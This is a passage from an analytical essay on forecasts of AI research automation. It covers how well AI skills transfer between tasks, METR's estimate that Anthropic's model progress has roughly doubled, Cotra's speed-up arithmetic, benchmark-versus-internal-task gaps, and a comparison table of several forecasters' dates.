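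New models from Anthropic and OpenAI had beaten Greenblatt's expectations more than once, and a large increase in training compute seemed to be coming. Models had also completed software projects that would take a person months or years. Claude, for example, had written a C compiler almost entirely on its own.

These projects were easy and cheap to check and did not need new ideas. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Greenblatt estimated that the models' time horizon on such projects was between a month and several years. This was about 20 times their horizon on METR's standard set of tasks, whereas Greenblatt had expected it to be about four times.

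Greenblatt's explanation is that when a task is easy to check, the developer can train the model on it, and the model can also check its own work while doing it. A model can write a set of tests, run them, fix whatever fails and continue for weeks, so a bad decision along the way rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt thinks this self-checking helps more than the training does. Models are much better at tasks they can check themselves than at tasks only a trainer can check, and the further drop to tasks that nobody can easily check seems smaller. If that is right, poor results on hard-to-check work are weaker evidence of failed transfer than they seem, because the model also can't easily check its own work on those tasks.

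Greenblatt's own trials suggest that agents may make little progress on a task that needs ideas, even if their work is easy to check. On two large, easily checked software projects, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task that was also easy to check, they made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. The research task involved improving something people had already optimised heavily, and the agents were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

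Greenblatt also thinks that taste does not currently generalise well between fields, and suggests in the same post that taste may come mainly from pretraining and from RL in the field itself. Pretraining improves perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall. Taste in fields with little RL would then improve at a third to a half of the overall pace, which would turn the 16 months in Illustration 1 into 32 to 48 months.

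Greenblatt did not think that a large share of AI research consisted of tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. Models could write fast code to a precise specification or build internal tools, but most experiments are expensive to check or need judgement. Greenblatt therefore expected a moderate speed-up, after which companies would quickly run into other limits, as in Illustration 2. However, Greenblatt sometimes partly compensated for the agents' poor taste by having them do a project far more thoroughly, and thought that very fast engineers with mediocre taste would still speed up research a lot.

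### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, an outside group, reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data.

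The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI help accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

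Readers cannot check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result still surprised well-informed people such as Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). So the September 2025 forecast of a steady trend was too low, at least for Anthropic's benchmark scores. The argument about environments may still be right, because the public evidence doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from better environments.

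Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers must be working to double overall progress. The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour speed-up has to be the square of that figure, or about 4 to 9 times.
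3. Each new improvement is harder to find than the last, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. After several months, the necessary speed-up may be about 10 times.

Cotra calls this very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

A tenfold speed-up would be important evidence about transfer within AI research. By the reasoning in Illustration 2, it is impossible if more than a tenth of the work gets no help from AI. A speed-up that large would therefore mean either that AI already helps with nearly every part of the job, including parts that are hard to score, or that researchers have moved towards work that AI does well. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but a model that can't do a task alone can still make a person much faster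 at it.

### Why gains on well-specified tasks leave transfer open

METR's estimate would be the same whether or not other skills had also sped up. Suppose well-specified skills used to gain three doublings a year while hard-to-score skills gained one and a half, a ratio of 0.5. Well-specified skills now gain six. If hard-to-score skills now gain three, the ratio is still 0.5 and the acceleration is general. If they still gain one and a half, the ratio has fallen to 0.25 and they have not accelerated.

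How widely the acceleration applies across tasks may depend on where the improvement came from. A better pretraining method should help with most tasks, while more RL on checkable tasks might help mainly with those. The public version of METR's report does not break down the acceleration by training stage. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gave the same warning about an earlier acceleration, which coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

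METR has since tested more open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from an expanded set of tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that judgement is still weak, but not how fast it is improving, because a model's designs could go from hopeless to nearly useful without any of them being counted as useful.

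*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with real work inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizon implied by METR's benchmark is 33 times as long as the one on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. This gap is about five doublings, which puts real work about 20 months behind the benchmark if horizons double every four months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, because the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks rose far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Slower improvement on real work than on benchmarks is what one would expect if transfer is weak.

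The size of the gap is uncertain. Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolated from the models' general scores, not measured directly. In March, Greenblatt estimated that the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was a factor of only two or three, and did not think it was growing quickly. Greenblatt used a 50 percent success rate, and a stricter standard may widen the gap if models are less reliable on messy work. Some of the difference between the two estimates could also reflect real growth in the gap since March.

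### What the forecasts rest on

The forecasters predict different events, so their dates are not directly comparable. Greenblatt gave the August forecasts in the debate with Patel, and Patel gave his in the November essay. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave theirs in a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

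| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | What the forecaster gives as grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Around 2030 or 2031 | Good but imperfect transfer from small research tasks to the real job |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | AI that beats all humans on the job | Median around 2033 | Some transfer to every field, much weaker in some than in others |
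| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months | AI research has measurable goals, so companies can train models for it directly |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 | Automated research fits many years of progress into one |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Full automation of the AI research process | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Research is already close to full automation |
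| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50 percent | Limits such as the need for huge amounts of data disappear as research speeds up |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same explosion before 2029 | 10 to 20 percent | Too little evidence that better AI can keep accelerating research without more compute and data |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | The same doubt about the feedback loop |

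Forecasters define automated research differently. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), Kokotajlo and the other forecasters predict a "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company reaches this point when it would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Greenblatt's March post set a stricter standard for full automation, under which firing all the humans would slow research by only about 5 percent.

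Suppose a company's AI working alone would make progress six times as fast as the best human team, and the two together would be ten times as fast. The company has reached the first milestone, but it is far from the second because firing its people would slow its progress by 40 percent. Weak transfer would delay the second milestone more, because AI can reach the first while making poor decisions about large experiments, as long as it makes up for them elsewhere.

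In March, Greenblatt's median forecast for a standard close to Kokotajlo's was early 2031. If "full automation" had its stricter meaning in August, Greenblatt's forecast had moved earlier by more than the difference between the two forecast dates. It also predates METR's report, which showed more acceleration than Greenblatt had expected.

That report led Lifland and colleagues to move their forecasts much earlier. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, the earliest forecast in the group. In November, all of them expected it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They calculated from METR's figures that AI help was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a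 speed-up by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent.

The forecasts use several methods, which depend on transfer to different degrees. One extends the recent rate of AI progress to research taste, and predicts the milestone by the end of 2027. This would be too early if taste improves more slowly than the measured skills. Another extends researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and predicts the milestone in mid-2028. Those reports cover the whole job, so they already reflect any transfer so far, although the researchers may overestimate their gains.

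### Which dates would move if transfer proved low

If practice on small research tasks did little to improve models' judgement about large training runs, Patel's and Kokotajlo's dates for automated research would move most, because they are the closest and leave little time for that judgement to catch up. If it improved at half the expected pace, the wait for it would double. Kokotajlo's forecast would be somewhat less affected, since it relies partly on an acceleration that has already happened.

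Greenblatt's date of 2030 or 2031 would change less because it already allows for imperfect transfer. It would still move considerably later if there were almost no transfer, since Greenblatt thinks decisions about large experiments are the most likely bottleneck. Erdil's forecasts would barely change. He told Patel that his main disagreement with Kokotajlo was about how strong the feedback loop would be with fixed compute and data. He had also co-written the essay predicting that RL on thousands of varied environments would give models general skill, so a person can make a late forecast without being pessimistic about transfer.

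The order changes if skills carry over within AI research but not from AI research to other fields. The dates for automated research would then not change. Greenblatt's date for AI that beats all humans on the job would be affected most, because Greenblatt expects models to learn unfamiliar jobs using skills from varied training environments. Patel's date for experts in every field would move less, as long as automated researchers found learning methods that worked in those fields. If those methods still needed data that only years of real work could supply, as Reed expects, Patel's date would slip too.

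Low transfer would also make an explosion in AI progress less likely, even if automated research arrived on time. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of the pace rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments stops extra labour from helping much. But compute could still run short later, or some methods might need testing at ever larger scales. Models with poor judgement about large experiments would reach these limits sooner, because they would waste more compute.
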